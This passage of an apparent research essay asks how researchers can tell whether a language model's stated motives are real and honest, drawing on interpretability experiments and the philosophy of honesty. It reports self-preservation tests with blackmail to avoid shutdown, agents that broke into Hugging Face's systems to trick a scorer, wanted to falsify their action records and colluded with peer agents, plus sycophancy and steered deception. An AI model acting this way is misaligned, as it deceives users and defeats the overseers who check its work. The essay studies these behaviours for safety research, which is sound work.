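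Gurnee and colleagues also tested a reason the model had stated. In a scenario where an AI assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was in a test in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. After they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test was therefore part of the reason it had behaved well, but probably not the main one, because the altered model still refused in the large majority of runs, citing ethical principles.

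A model may also defend a choice it didn't make. The experimenters asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for that option. The lens meanwhile gave a high score to the word "BUT", which suggests that the model registered a conflict it didn't express. Its argument couldn't have been the reason for the choice, because the experimenters had made the choice.

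### Attributing a motive after a real incident

After a real incident, investigators may have to rely almost entirely on what models wrote and did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined why the agents did this in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

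METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Stealing answers seemed less important. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. According to METR, they joined because they thought it would help a shared effort to cheat the scorer, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

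The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They did not examine activations, and they couldn't run the main model, so they couldn't change a suspected motive and see whether the agents still joined.

The agents' behaviour gives some independent support to the conclusion about the scorer. They had already worked out how to generate codes that would have earned them full marks. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, so they put enormous effort into getting around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented the check. As with Othello, the explanation has to cite what the agents believed, because their behaviour would make little sense if they had only wanted the codes.

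The chains of thought are also more credible because the agents showed little interest in disguising them. Many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions but seemed to assume that the scorer would not look at their reasoning.

The conclusion about helping peers is less certain. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, so they may have been following a trained habit or treating one another's requests as instructions. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' motives look better than they were.

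### When a stated motive helps to produce conduct

A model's account of its motives can influence what it does next, because everything in the chain of thought becomes input for the text that follows. If a model writes "I should be honest even if the user is disappointed", an honest answer becomes the likely continuation, so the sentence might help cause the honesty even if the model had no such motive before writing it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests how far written reasoning constrains an answer by inserting errors into the reasoning and observing the effect. An experimenter could alter stated motives in the same way, for example by replacing a remark about honesty with one about grades.

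Training might make this influence permanent. When developers reward a response, training strengthens whatever in the model made that response likely. Some writers on AI alignment argue that this includes the motive a model expresses while reasoning towards its answer. If a model repeatedly reasons from a concern for honesty to an honest answer, and training rewards both, the concern could become a stable cause of its behaviour. A habit of writing about honesty to impress the grader would presumably grow stronger in the same way, so proponents limit the claim to cases where the stated motive reads as sincere.

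*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) indirectly supports this view. It reports that GPT-4.1, after being trained to give outdated names for birds, began to answer unrelated questions as if it came from the nineteenth century. Training on a narrow kind of output had apparently strengthened a whole character who would produce it.

Gurnee and colleagues took partial records of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on tasks, interrupted each one with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained the model to reply with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Although they trained it only on the reflections, not on the tasks themselves, the model behaved better in the original situations when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" also became prominent in its J-space, and removing the directions for these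 words undid most of the improvement.

This is good evidence that teaching a model to state certain principles can change its behaviour through the same representations. Such training also makes the model's statements weaker evidence on their own, because a model trained to profess honesty would probably do so whether or not the training had affected its conduct. In this experiment, the evidence that the principles had become operative was the improved behaviour and the effect of removing those directions.

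## Testing whether a statement served an aim

A model that internally represents Canberra as Australia's capital may still agree with a user who says it is Sydney. It might agree to spare the user embarrassment, to obey a developer's instruction, to earn a high rating, or to hide the extent of its knowledge from an evaluator. Its internal representation of the capital is the same in all four cases, so a researcher who wants to identify the motive has to show what the agreement was meant to achieve.

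Knowing how developers trained a model isn't enough to show that its statement served an aim. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish an incentive from an intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training, but it may still fail to act on the incentive, for instance because training was too short. They say a system has an intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they acknowledge that researchers don't agree on how to measure this.

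### Securing the outcome by other means

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that researchers can test. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but would not want to if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

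The definition separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

An agent may also have several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so donating is worth 3 overall. If she could get one of the benefits without donating, keeping her money would be worth only 2, and she would still donate. If she could get two of them, keeping it would be worth 4, and she would stop. Ward and colleagues therefore allow several outcomes to be secured together, provided that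 no smaller set would be enough to change the agent's choice. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend that, because securing it would make no difference to her choice.

To put this in symbols, let π be the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, and let π′ be a policy it could have followed instead. *U* is the agent's total utility, *Y* is a set of outcomes, and *W* is the set of circumstances in which they are secured. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y*, in those circumstances, if for some π′

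E[*U*(π)] ≤ E[*U*(π′, with *Y* fixed in *W* as it would be under π)]

and no smaller *Y* or *W* satisfies the inequality. The left side is what the agent expects from the policy it follows. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in *Y* regardless. Both expectations depend on the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. *W* is needed because some outcomes occur whatever the agent does. A video app may show addictive clips to keep people watching, but it does not intend this result when the user has fallen asleep with the app running.

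### Holding approval fixed in the Sydney case

Suppose a model values a user's approval at 2 and an accurate answer at 1. Agreeing with her false claim about Sydney is worth 2 and correcting it is worth 1, so the model agrees. If she were going to approve either way, agreeing would still be worth 2, but correcting her would be worth 3. The model would then correct her, so it agreed in order to win her approval. A model that cared only about accuracy but trusted the user too much would agree even if her approval were guaranteed, because the guarantee would not change which answer it thought was right.

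The same method applies to the other aims. If the aim in the left column explains the model's agreement with the user, then guaranteeing the outcome in the right column should lead the model to correct them, provided it has at least a slight preference for accuracy.

| Possible aim | What the experimenter secures |
|---|---|
| Sparing her embarrassment | A correction will not embarrass her |
| Obeying the developer | The developer accepts either answer |
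| Earning a high rating | Both answers get the same rating |
| Hiding its knowledge | The evaluator already knows that it can name the capital |

An experimenter can also test whether the model aims to keep the user misinformed, using a case where she will keep believing the answer is Sydney whatever the model says. A model with that aim would gain nothing by agreeing with her, but a model that agrees to win approval should still agree, because a correction would still annoy her. In the second case, her false belief is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car, and the agreement is not strategic deception.

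Under this definition, a system can intend means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. If a model pursues approval only because approval leads to a good rating, it intends both. To test this, an experimenter could guarantee the good rating and check whether approval still affects the model's answer.

The test is harder to apply when the model corrects the user. A model that does this only to get a good grade loses that reason once the grade is guaranteed, but it may go on correcting her because it has no reason to agree with her either. The experimenter could give it a reason to agree by introducing a user who dislikes contradiction, although a model with only a mild concern for the truth might then agree with her too.

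### Inferring the aim from behaviour

We cannot directly observe a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition of intention. Let Γ(*M*) be the system's policy in an environment *M*, and let *M*\* be the same environment with some outcomes guaranteed. The system behaviourally intends those outcomes if Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*\*) and guaranteeing any smaller set of them would leave the policy unchanged. The two versions are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected utility under every possible intervention and always switches to the alternative when two policies are tied.

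A demonstration with GPT-4 applies this method. The prompt told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and when the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when she mentioned a banana herself but continued when she mentioned an apple, which shows that it was not just reacting to the name of a fruit. Because the prompt supplied the aim, the demonstration checks the method on a known aim and doesn't discover a hidden one.

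In another case, the result was ambiguous. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that she already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had wanted her to learn to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until she named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have known but given more weight to avoiding harm once she mentioned C-4. Under either explanation, the added sentence affected GPT-4 by naming C-4, and not only by establishing that the user already knew how to make it.

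The same thing could happen with Sydney. If the user says, "I'll be happy whatever you answer," she promises her approval but also seems to invite frankness, and an obedient model might correct her because of that invitation. The experimenter would need a control in which she invites frankness without promising approval.

Ward and colleagues' account assumes a system that uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, and they caution that it is unclear how far this is true of language models. They argue that GPT-4 meets the assumption closely enough for the test to be useful. This seems optimistic for sycophancy, since a small change of wording can change a model's answer without changing any aim it could plausibly have.

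### Changing the aim but not the truth signal

Researchers could look inside the model for a representation of the supposed aim, alter it directly, and check whether the model's statement changes while its truth signal stays the same. They would not need to add a sentence that the model could interpret in several ways.

As described earlier, the approval-seeking model's tendency to agree was *t* + *a* − *e*, where *t* is the weight of the user's testimony, *a* is the weight of pleasing her, and *e* is the model's own evidence against the claim.

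| Intervention | *t* | *a* | *e* | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Agrees |
| Removes the wish to please | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 | Corrects |
| Strengthens the error signal by mistake | 1 | 3 | 5 | −1 | Corrects |

The bottom two rows have the same answer, so the researchers can tell them apart only by measuring *e*. They should also check *t*, for example by testing whether a reliable source still influences the model as much as before. Shapira and colleagues' removal of 1,000 weights would fail that check, because it also weakened the influence of reliable sources.

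They would also need a truth probe like Jayabahu's, fitted to a mixture of truthful and untruthful answers, so that its reading doesn't change merely because the answer did. The closest experiments each do part of this.

### Transplanting a goal

The clearest evidence that a goal representation controls behaviour comes from an experiment with coding tasks. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) count an internal state as a goal if it forms before the action, can be carried out by different means in different settings, and persists during the action. They gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and identified 122 attention heads whose outputs encoded the next task.

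From these outputs alone, the model could describe the next task in words more than 90% of the time, three tokens before it began the code. When the researchers copied the outputs from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same task in C++. The signal therefore specified the task, and the model determined which tokens would carry it out. Such dependence on content distinguishes a reason from a bias toward certain words.

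The same study shows how easily a test of necessity can fail. Stopping the 122 heads from reading the task description barely reduced the model's performance, but doing the same to a broader set of 250 heads reduced it sharply. Other parts of the model could apparently take over, as in Amelie's case.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also argue that the model repeatedly rereads the task description and compares it with the code written so far, rather than carrying a goal forward from token to token. If instructions to deceive work this way, altering the aim at a single token may have little effect, because the model can recover it from the prompt at the next one. The result may not apply to an aim acquired in training, because the model has no such text to reread.

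These goals are steps that the prompt specified. They show what the model is about to do but not why it complies, so finding "agree with the user" in the same heads would not reveal whether the model was seeking approval. Interventions have also been less successful with agents that plan their own moves. Steering had little effect in Okcu and colleagues' grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for gpt-oss-20b in a similar setting, where the agent's internal states were consistent with pursuing a goal but simple patching did not reliably change what it did.

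### Steering deception and emotion

Other researchers have changed deceptive behaviour itself. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a fact and an incentive to hide it, without telling the model to deceive. Luikham derived a deception direction at the last token of separate prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive, then used that direction to steer the model in the uninstructed scenarios. Another language model rated the answers for deception from 0 to 100.

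| Type of deception | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 1.3 | 6.2 | 84.8 |
| Omission | 17.4 | 49.7 | 75.5 |

In the few scenarios where the unsteered model fabricated an answer, subtracting the direction made about 97% of the answers honest. Random directions made 35% honest on average, so some of the fabrications were easy to disrupt, but subtracting this direction had a much larger effect.

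This shows that instructed and uninstructed deception share some causal mechanisms, but not what the model was trying to achieve. Luikham did not measure a truth signal separately, so the steering might have changed what the model represented as true, how strongly the incentive influenced it, or how readily it disclosed information. Probes barely detected uninstructed deception at the last prompt token (balanced accuracy 0.53), yet directions taken from that token were the most effective for steering. Researchers who look for an aim only where a probe can detect it may therefore miss the best place to intervene.

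An intervention can also succeed without changing the aim. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that role vectors, obtained by comparing a model playing a role with its default state, can control sycophancy about as well as a vector built for that purpose. Making a model more critical in general might stop it from agreeing about Sydney even if its wish for approval, or its trust in the user, were unchanged.

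Anthropic has reported 171 representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including desperation, that influence its outputs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds the evidence for functional emotions mixed, because these representations alter the output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. Even so, if reducing desperation made a model lie less, desperation would help to explain the lies, but we would still have to ask what aim they served.

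### What strategic deception would require

Thormann's draft *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* tries to state everything a researcher would have to show. It builds on Chalmers's idea of generalized attitudes. A "g-belief" that *p* and a "g-desire" for *q* are states that together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true. The two must also be separable, so that changing one while keeping the other can change the behaviour. A thermostat qualifies because its reading and its target can vary independently, whereas an animal's warning call that always triggers flight does not.

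On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone about *p* if:

1. its behaviour causes her to believe *p*, which is false, or prevents her from coming to believe the truth;
2. it g-believes that *p* is false;
3. it g-desires that she believe *p*, or that she not believe the truth;
4. it g-believes that its behaviour will have this effect; and
5. these states produce the behaviour in the way that they function to do.

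Behaviour that fails to mislead the user can still be attempted strategic deception. In the Sydney case, lie-detection probes provide evidence about the second condition. A model that agrees only for approval may meet that condition but not the third, since it isn't aiming to keep the user believing the claim about Sydney. A model that agrees by reflex lacks the flexible combination of states that the last condition requires.

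Whether a state has a "function" here depends on its history: designers must have intended it, or training must have selected it for its effects. This definition allows for false beliefs and desires that backfire. It also means that activations alone cannot fully establish a g-belief, because two identical networks could in principle have different histories. Thormann would presumably reply that useful states of this kind hardly ever arise by accident.

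Thormann concludes that researchers have not yet adequately shown that candidate beliefs and desires work together to cause deceptive outputs. The best evidence in Thormann's draft is a 2024 experiment in which Yang and colleagues prompted models to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. In models that could lie, the activations for true and false statements swapped places in the final layers, and replacing those activations with ones from honest runs restored honest answers. But we would also expect this result if the final layers encode the coming answer, because copying in an honest answer would then stop the lie whatever its aim.

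Thormann proposes testing whether a model represents how its own words affect a listener's beliefs. Researchers would train a probe to detect when another agent acquires a true or false belief, check whether that representation is active at the end of a deceptive answer, and disrupt it to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving. A positive result would be good evidence for the fourth condition but would not establish the third, because a good teacher also has to keep track of what her students will believe. If the disruption made the model equally bad at explaining things, it would have damaged a general ability to predict beliefs rather than an aim to mislead.

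### When several aims fit

No finite set of tests can rule out every rival aim. Pleasing the user and getting a high rating usually lead to the same answer. An experimenter who thinks of both aims can distinguish them, but she can secure only the outcomes she has thought of. Ten candidate outcomes give 1,023 combinations to secure, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking every relevant set is infeasible in practice.

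Internal evidence can rule out some of these rival explanations. For example, a reliable truth signal would distinguish a model that aims to inform the user but is mistaken from one that represents the truth but aims to please her. Internal evidence can also suggest that no single aim explains a model's behaviour. If the same aim of pleasing the user led a model to give way on both facts and opinions, we might expect the steering vectors for the two behaviours to be similar. Baez and colleagues found that these vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma but −0.11 in Llama, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The two behaviours may have separate causes in Llama, although a single aim could also produce them through different mechanisms.

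A model that agrees with a user may be seeking approval, or training may have taught it to agree whenever the conversation contains signs that the user wants agreement. Removing those signs would stop the agreement in either case, so this test would not rule out a trained reflex. A better test would make disagreement the way to win approval. If the user says that she is delighted when people prove her wrong, a model that seeks approval should correct her, while one with the reflex might still agree. A broad enough set of reflexes could also pass this test, but the more unfamiliar situations they cover, the less convincing it is to call them mere reflexes.

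If two aims explain all of a system's behaviour equally well, interpretationists may deny that there is any further fact about which one it has. Some proposals for governing AI don't require such a fact. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then averaging the scores. They have not yet validated the scale. It measures how goal-directed a system is but doesn't identify the goal, so a model could get the same score whether it was trying to help its user or mislead her.

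The interpretationist objection is weaker if the evidence to be explained includes internal computation, as Chalmers allows. Two aims that fit the same answers may then imply different results when researchers alter a particular representation. If no possible intervention or situation would distinguish the two aims, choosing between them gives us no reason to trust the model more or less. In practice, the difficulty is with aims that would lead to different answers only in untested situations.

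## Whether a functional motive can be an honest one

Suppose a user says that Australia's capital is Sydney, and a model tells her it is Canberra. Researchers find that the answer depended on the model registering her claim as false, and that it would have been the same with no grade or approval at stake. They have found a functional motive, but it could still be the wrong sort of motive for honesty. Philosophers have only recently tried to say what the right sort is. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2022), Christian Miller of Wake Forest University says he found only two articles on the virtue of honesty in fifty years of philosophy journals.

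### Miller's account

Miller's 2021 definition of honesty, which Um quotes in *Honesty* (2023), covers both what an honest person does and why. She is reliably disposed not to intentionally distort the facts as she sees them. She refrains mainly for good reasons, which are strong enough to hold in varied circumstances and apply to everyone she deals with. She also has no significant bad motive for distorting the facts.

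In the podcast interview *What does it mean to say that honesty is a neglected virtue?*, Miller explains the phrase "as she sees them" with the example of a man who has only ever heard that the Earth is flat. The man is honest if he says it is flat, but not if he says it is round because he fears ridicule, even though that is true. By the same standard, a model that represents Sydney as Australia's capital and says so is mistaken but not dishonest. This standard suits interpretability research because a truth probe is also meant to read the facts as the model represents them. In *Honesty and the Truth*, Dougherty (2024) argues against tying honesty to the speaker's own view of the facts. If he is right, researchers would presumably have to check whether the model's view is accurate, as well as read it.

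Miller's account of dishonesty requires intentional distortion, but *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency* points out that it does not require a conscious plan. The speaker needs only some positive psychological orientation toward presenting things one way while taking them to be another. A functional state could serve as that orientation. Miller also counts misleading, cheating and bullshitting as failures of honesty, so a model can fail to be honest without asserting anything false.

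Miller allows many kinds of motive, including friendship, caring, justice and duty, but excludes self-interest. Um quotes several answers that Miller would accept from someone who admitted to past business failures when lying was easier, including "I don't lie to my friends" and "It would not have been honest." In an essay for the Templeton Foundation, Miller rules out telling the truth just to make a good impression, avoid punishment or secure rewards in the afterlife, however reliably a person does it. A model that corrected every error only to get a high rating would fail Miller's test for the same reason.

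A model that told the truth to maintain a flattering description of itself would probably fail too. Miller (2020) says in *Motivation and the Virtue of Honesty* that wanting to be an honest person could be admirable, but that wanting to think of oneself as honest is a very different desire.

### Asking more of the motive, or less

Um thinks Miller accepts too many motives as honest. If kindness and fairness both count, honesty looks like a way of being kind or fair rather than a separate virtue. Um proposes that honesty has a single characteristic motive, respect for the other person's right not to be deceived. In one example, Mola asks his friend Anya for the capital of Chile. Neither has anything to gain from the answer, and she tells him it is Santiago because he has a claim not to be misled. In another, Jim tells Julie that Wayne plans to assault her, purely out of concern for her well-being.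 Um calls this benevolent but not, strictly speaking, honest, because Jim would lie to her if a lie served her better on another occasion.

This dispute matters in practice because developers train models to be helpful. A model that corrects users only to benefit them might satisfy Miller but not Um. To distinguish the two motives, an experimenter would need cases in which the user would be better off deceived. If the model meets Um's standard, the fact that the user would be deceived should still count against lying in these cases, although other considerations may outweigh it. Um adds that a person can act on such a reason without consciously considering it.

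The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003, revised 2026) holds that the virtue of honesty requires more than acting for the right reason. An honest person also prefers honest friends, is distressed when people close to her act dishonestly, and acts honestly without having to resist temptation. No experiment on a truth signal comes close to establishing all of this. On this view, a functional motive might make a single act honest without giving the system the full virtue.

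Driver sets a less demanding standard in *Uneasy Virtue*, where she holds that a virtue is simply a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. Hartman (2015), in *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck*, discusses Driver's example of a doctor who vaccinates children skilfully and whom parents will seek out even though he may care only about his income. If Driver is right, a model that corrects people only to get a good grade could have the virtue of honesty, provided that its corrections do enough good.

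Hartman objects to Driver's view using another of her examples, an imaginary society in which beating children at a certain age doubles their lifespan. A few members beat them purely for enjoyment. Driver's definition makes their trait a moral virtue. She finds this counterintuitive herself, but tries to explain the intuition away. Hartman suggests also counting a trait's effects in nearby possible worlds, which differ only slightly from the actual one. The paid doctor may look worse on this test, because in a nearby world he could earn more by giving children vaccinations they don't need. So even under a theory that ignores motives, there is a reason to ask what a model would do if it were rewarded more for false statements than for true ones.

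### What researchers could observe

Miller's conditions suggest four observations, and current experiments have touched on each of them.

| What honesty requires | What researchers would look for | What experiments have found |
|---|---|---|
| The facts as the model sees them guide what it says | Its answers change when researchers alter its truth signal | Silencing an error signal made Gemma-2-2B correct users less, but made Qwen3-8B agree with them less |
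| The motive is strong enough to resist temptation | Its answers still depend on the signal when a falsehood would pay | Given an incentive to hide a fact, Llama-3.1-70B seldom fabricated but often omitted; the experiment did not measure a truth signal |
| The disposition is reliable | The dependence holds across topics and personas | Some truth directions can be read across many topics, but the Bird Labs model seemed to register its hidden goal only with some users |
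| No significant motive favours distortion | Its answers do not depend instead on a represented reward or audience | Telling models that the user would not see the answer made little difference, but approval earned nothing either way |

The results come from different models and tasks, so we can't combine them to draw a conclusion about any one model. Most of the evidence on reliability also concerns what a probe can detect. A truth direction that a probe can detect across topics might control the model's answers on only a few of them.

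Experiments on people show why researchers need to test cases where falsehood is rewarded. In the podcast, Miller describes students who took a test of 20 problems and earned 50 cents for each correct answer. When someone else graded the test, they averaged 7 correct answers. When they graded it themselves and could destroy the evidence, they reported an average of 14. When they signed their university's honour code first, the average went back to 7. Researchers could not have learned from the independently graded test alone that many of these students would cheat. Miller warns that psychologists have failed to replicate many famous findings, though not findings about honesty in particular, and he bases his conclusions on dozens of cheating studies.

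The temptation should be able to influence the model. Money is a poor choice for most models, but a user who dislikes being contradicted or a grader with a wrong answer key might work. If a model keeps correcting the user when the answer key lists Sydney, it is not doing so for the grade. It may still represent the grader, but Miller excludes only significant motives for distortion, and Um also allows an honest person to have selfish reasons if they are compatible with respect for the other person's right.

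An honest speaker's answers may also depend on the audience. Um argues that a woman has a right not to be deceived by her husband about whether he cheated on her, while a stranger may have no comparable right. A model could reasonably tell a patient something it would withhold from her employer. The fourth observation counts against honesty only if a change of audience leads the model to mislead someone.

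Even a model that passed all four tests might lack a good motive, because a broad enough habit of stating what it registers as true could produce the same results. A further test would be to ask for a false statement that will deceive nobody, such as a wrong option for a quiz question about Australia's capital. An honest model should supply "Sydney" without difficulty, whereas one that insists on correcting the quiz has a compulsion to state truths. The encyclopedia similarly says that an honest person is not simply someone who tells the truth because it is the truth, since she need not be tactless or indiscreet. She treats "That would be a lie" as a strong reason against saying something.

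A probe for knowing falsehoods may come closer to detecting that consideration than a truth probe. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false whether it appears in a quiz or in an answer to a tourist, but only the answer would be a lie. The *Telling FIBS* results suggest that models represent something like this difference. If the representation gives a model a reason not to lie, removing it should make the model lie more often when lying would be advantageous, but should not change its answers to quiz requests.

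### What training rewarded and what the model acts on

Developers reward models for accurate answers, but a model does not necessarily give accurate answers to get the reward. The reward may explain how the model came to answer accurately without being its current reason for doing so. In the same way, a person may have become truthful because her parents praised her for it, yet tell the truth as an adult without any thought of praise.

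The evolution of guilt is a more extreme case. *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows the standard account that guilt evolved because human survival depended on other people. But someone who feels guilty about a lie is bothered by the lie itself and isn't calculating her chances of survival.

Training can work in the same way. Suppose a model is rewarded whenever it corrects the claim about Sydney. The reward strengthens whatever produced the correction, which could be a state that counts against misleading the user, a state that represents the grader and leads the model to try to please it, or a habit triggered by the words. All three have the same history of reward, but reward is the operative reason only in the second case. Some models do represent a grader and act on it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face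 wrote at length about how to trick their grader.

A model's training history doesn't establish that its motive is honest either. Um describes a boy whose mother brought him up so strictly that he became obsessed with not lying. He doesn't tell the truth for praise, and he may no longer fear her, but Um finds little to admire in his motive. Researchers who know only that training rewarded a model for being truthful can't tell whether the model resembles the boy or the adult who now values honesty.

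On Thormann's account, history helps determine whether a state counts as a belief or a desire. Even so, reward need not be part of the state's content. Training could preserve a state because it led to reward, while the state was about which city is the capital.

### Accuracy without care

A pocket calculator would pass all four tests. Its output depends on the result it has computed, it gives the same answer whatever anyone would prefer, it works for every sum within its range, and it represents no reward or audience. Nobody thinks it is honest. If a language model's answers depend on a truth signal in the same way, the model seems to be an accurate instrument too. Even an occasional lapse would not have to involve dishonesty, since the model might be indifferent to whether it speaks truly. Miller treats bullshitting as a failure of honesty, so he can't dismiss the worry.

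Part of the answer is that a calculator can't compute 12 and display 13 to mislead someone, whereas many language models can do the equivalent. Jayabahu's models told allies the secret bit and told rivals the opposite. When a system can use the same information to inform or to mislead, and it informs even when misleading would be to its advantage, something in it is selecting between the two, which a calculator never has to do.

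Honesty also may not require caring about truth as such. Um distinguishes intellectual honesty, a disposition to seek and honour truth, from moral honesty, a way of treating the person one is talking to. Anya does not have to care about the geography of Chile, but she does have to give weight to the fact that Mola would be deceived. If so, the objection is right that dependence on truth is not enough, but the missing element is regard for the listener. In a model, this would be a state that represents what the user will come to believe and counts against making her believe something false. It should lead the model to avoid misleading her with true statements as well as false ones. Thormann proposes looking for a representation of the listener's beliefs, but researchers would also have to show that it restrains the model.

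### Nothing to lose

A more radical objection is that language models have no motives at all, and so no honest ones. Keshet denies that reasons guide their outputs. The essay on trust argues that models have nothing to lose. People feel pain when they harm others, fear exclusion, and live among neighbours who remember betrayals. These pressures push them back toward norms when they break them. A model has no pain or fear of death. According to the essay, losing reward in training is not the same as feeling a loss, and an agent with nothing at stake will produce a biased judgment as easily as a fair one because nothing in it resists the bias.

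One reply draws on Davidson's definition of a pro-attitude, since he did not say that an agent must feel it. Thormann's generalized desires make the idea testable, and a model might have such a desire without feeling anything.

Another reply comes from the essay itself, which concedes that we trust bridges and calculators, though they feel no pain, and that pain does not make people's judgments correct. Pain sets off the process that corrects a lapse. If that role is what matters, another state might fill it. The essay insists that the process runs by being felt, but researchers can investigate whether anything inside a model resists a lapse. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to defend an option it had rejected, the Jacobian lens picked up a "BUT" that may be a faint equivalent of unease, though it rarely stopped the model from defending the option.

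These replies defend the claim that a model can have a motive, but not that it can have the whole virtue of honesty. Miller says that a virtue concerns thinking and feeling as well as behaviour, and according to the encyclopedia, an honest person should be shocked when those close to her are dishonest. If those reactions must be felt, and models feel nothing, a model could do the honest thing for an honest reason and still lack the virtue.

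### An honest character

Someone might accept that the text comes from an honest motive but attribute that motive to a character. Developers train a model to write as a truthful assistant, and the assistant's concern for truth may be no more the model's than Othello's jealousy is the actor's. A different prompt can make the same model write as a con artist. In some models, beliefs already vary with the persona, and training can give one persona a goal that another seems to lack. A concern for truth that a paragraph of instructions can replace hardly fits the encyclopedia's description of a virtue as going "all the way down."

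The comparison with an actor relies on the actor having reasons offstage. We can say that he plays an honest man for the wages because we know that he wants wages and that this desire explains his choice of words. The same claim about a model would require a further state in the model that selects the honest character because of what that character achieves. If researchers found that a model adopted a truthful persona whenever it detected signs of an evaluation, and dropped it when those signs were removed, its honesty would be a means to something else. If they found nothing of the sort, the character's concern for truth might be the model's only motive, even if we call the character a role.

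Some evidence suggests that a trained character can affect how a model behaves. For example, learning to write principled reflections improved Claude Haiku 4.5's conduct even when nobody asked it for a reflection. By contrast, characters created by a prompt alone barely changed the truth probe's readings. Personas therefore differ in how deeply they affect a model, and researchers can measure some of the difference.

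Miller says that a poker player who bluffs isn't dishonest, because the game suspends the norms of honesty. A model that plays a swindler in a story the user requested has a similar excuse. It doesn't have that excuse if a developer tells it to play a confused tourist and the user takes its remarks about Sydney at face value.

The objection succeeds against sweeping claims. A model that is truthful as an assistant but deceptive under many other ordinary prompts does not have a trait that is consistent across situations. Miller mentions "local" traits, which are stable over time but confined to certain circumstances. An honest persona might have such a trait, and a user who only meets that persona could reasonably rely on it, though she would want to know what could replace that persona.

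### Why the evidence is lopsided

Researchers can refute a claim of honesty much more easily than they can establish one. Suppose a validated probe shows that a model represents the Sydney claim as false while agreeing with it. Suppose also that the model corrects the user when her approval is guaranteed, but not when the prompt has the same friendly wording without the guarantee. This would be good evidence that the model knowingly told her something false to win her approval, and it would then be very hard to argue that the model was honest on that occasion, however it behaves at other times.

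The result would not show that the model lacks honesty as a trait. In the podcast, Miller says that virtues come in degrees and that Abraham Lincoln could have told a few lies and still been honest. Even a deliberate lie may be justified. Miller thinks that someone hiding a Jewish family from the Nazis should lie about it, because compassion outweighs honesty. Um says that this lie isn't dishonest at all, since a would-be murderer has forfeited the right not to be deceived about where his victim is. A difference between what a model represents internally and what it outputs therefore needs evidence about the aim before it counts against the model on either point.

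Establishing honesty is harder because the last part of Miller's definition requires the absence of something. The essay on trust reports that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 that researchers who look inside a model may find evidence of a hidden goal, but if they find nothing, they can't easily tell whether there was nothing to find. It is unclear whether ruling one out would require understanding 90% of the model or 99%.

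Behavioural tests have a similar limit. A model that would lie for gain in 1% of situations would pass 300 tests drawn independently from the full range of situations only about 5% of the time, so passing them all would be good evidence against a lapse rate that high. But a model that would lie in one situation in 10,000 would pass all 300 about 97% of the time, and at a million conversations a day it would still lie about 100 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. A model that recognises tests may pass them all and behave differently elsewhere.

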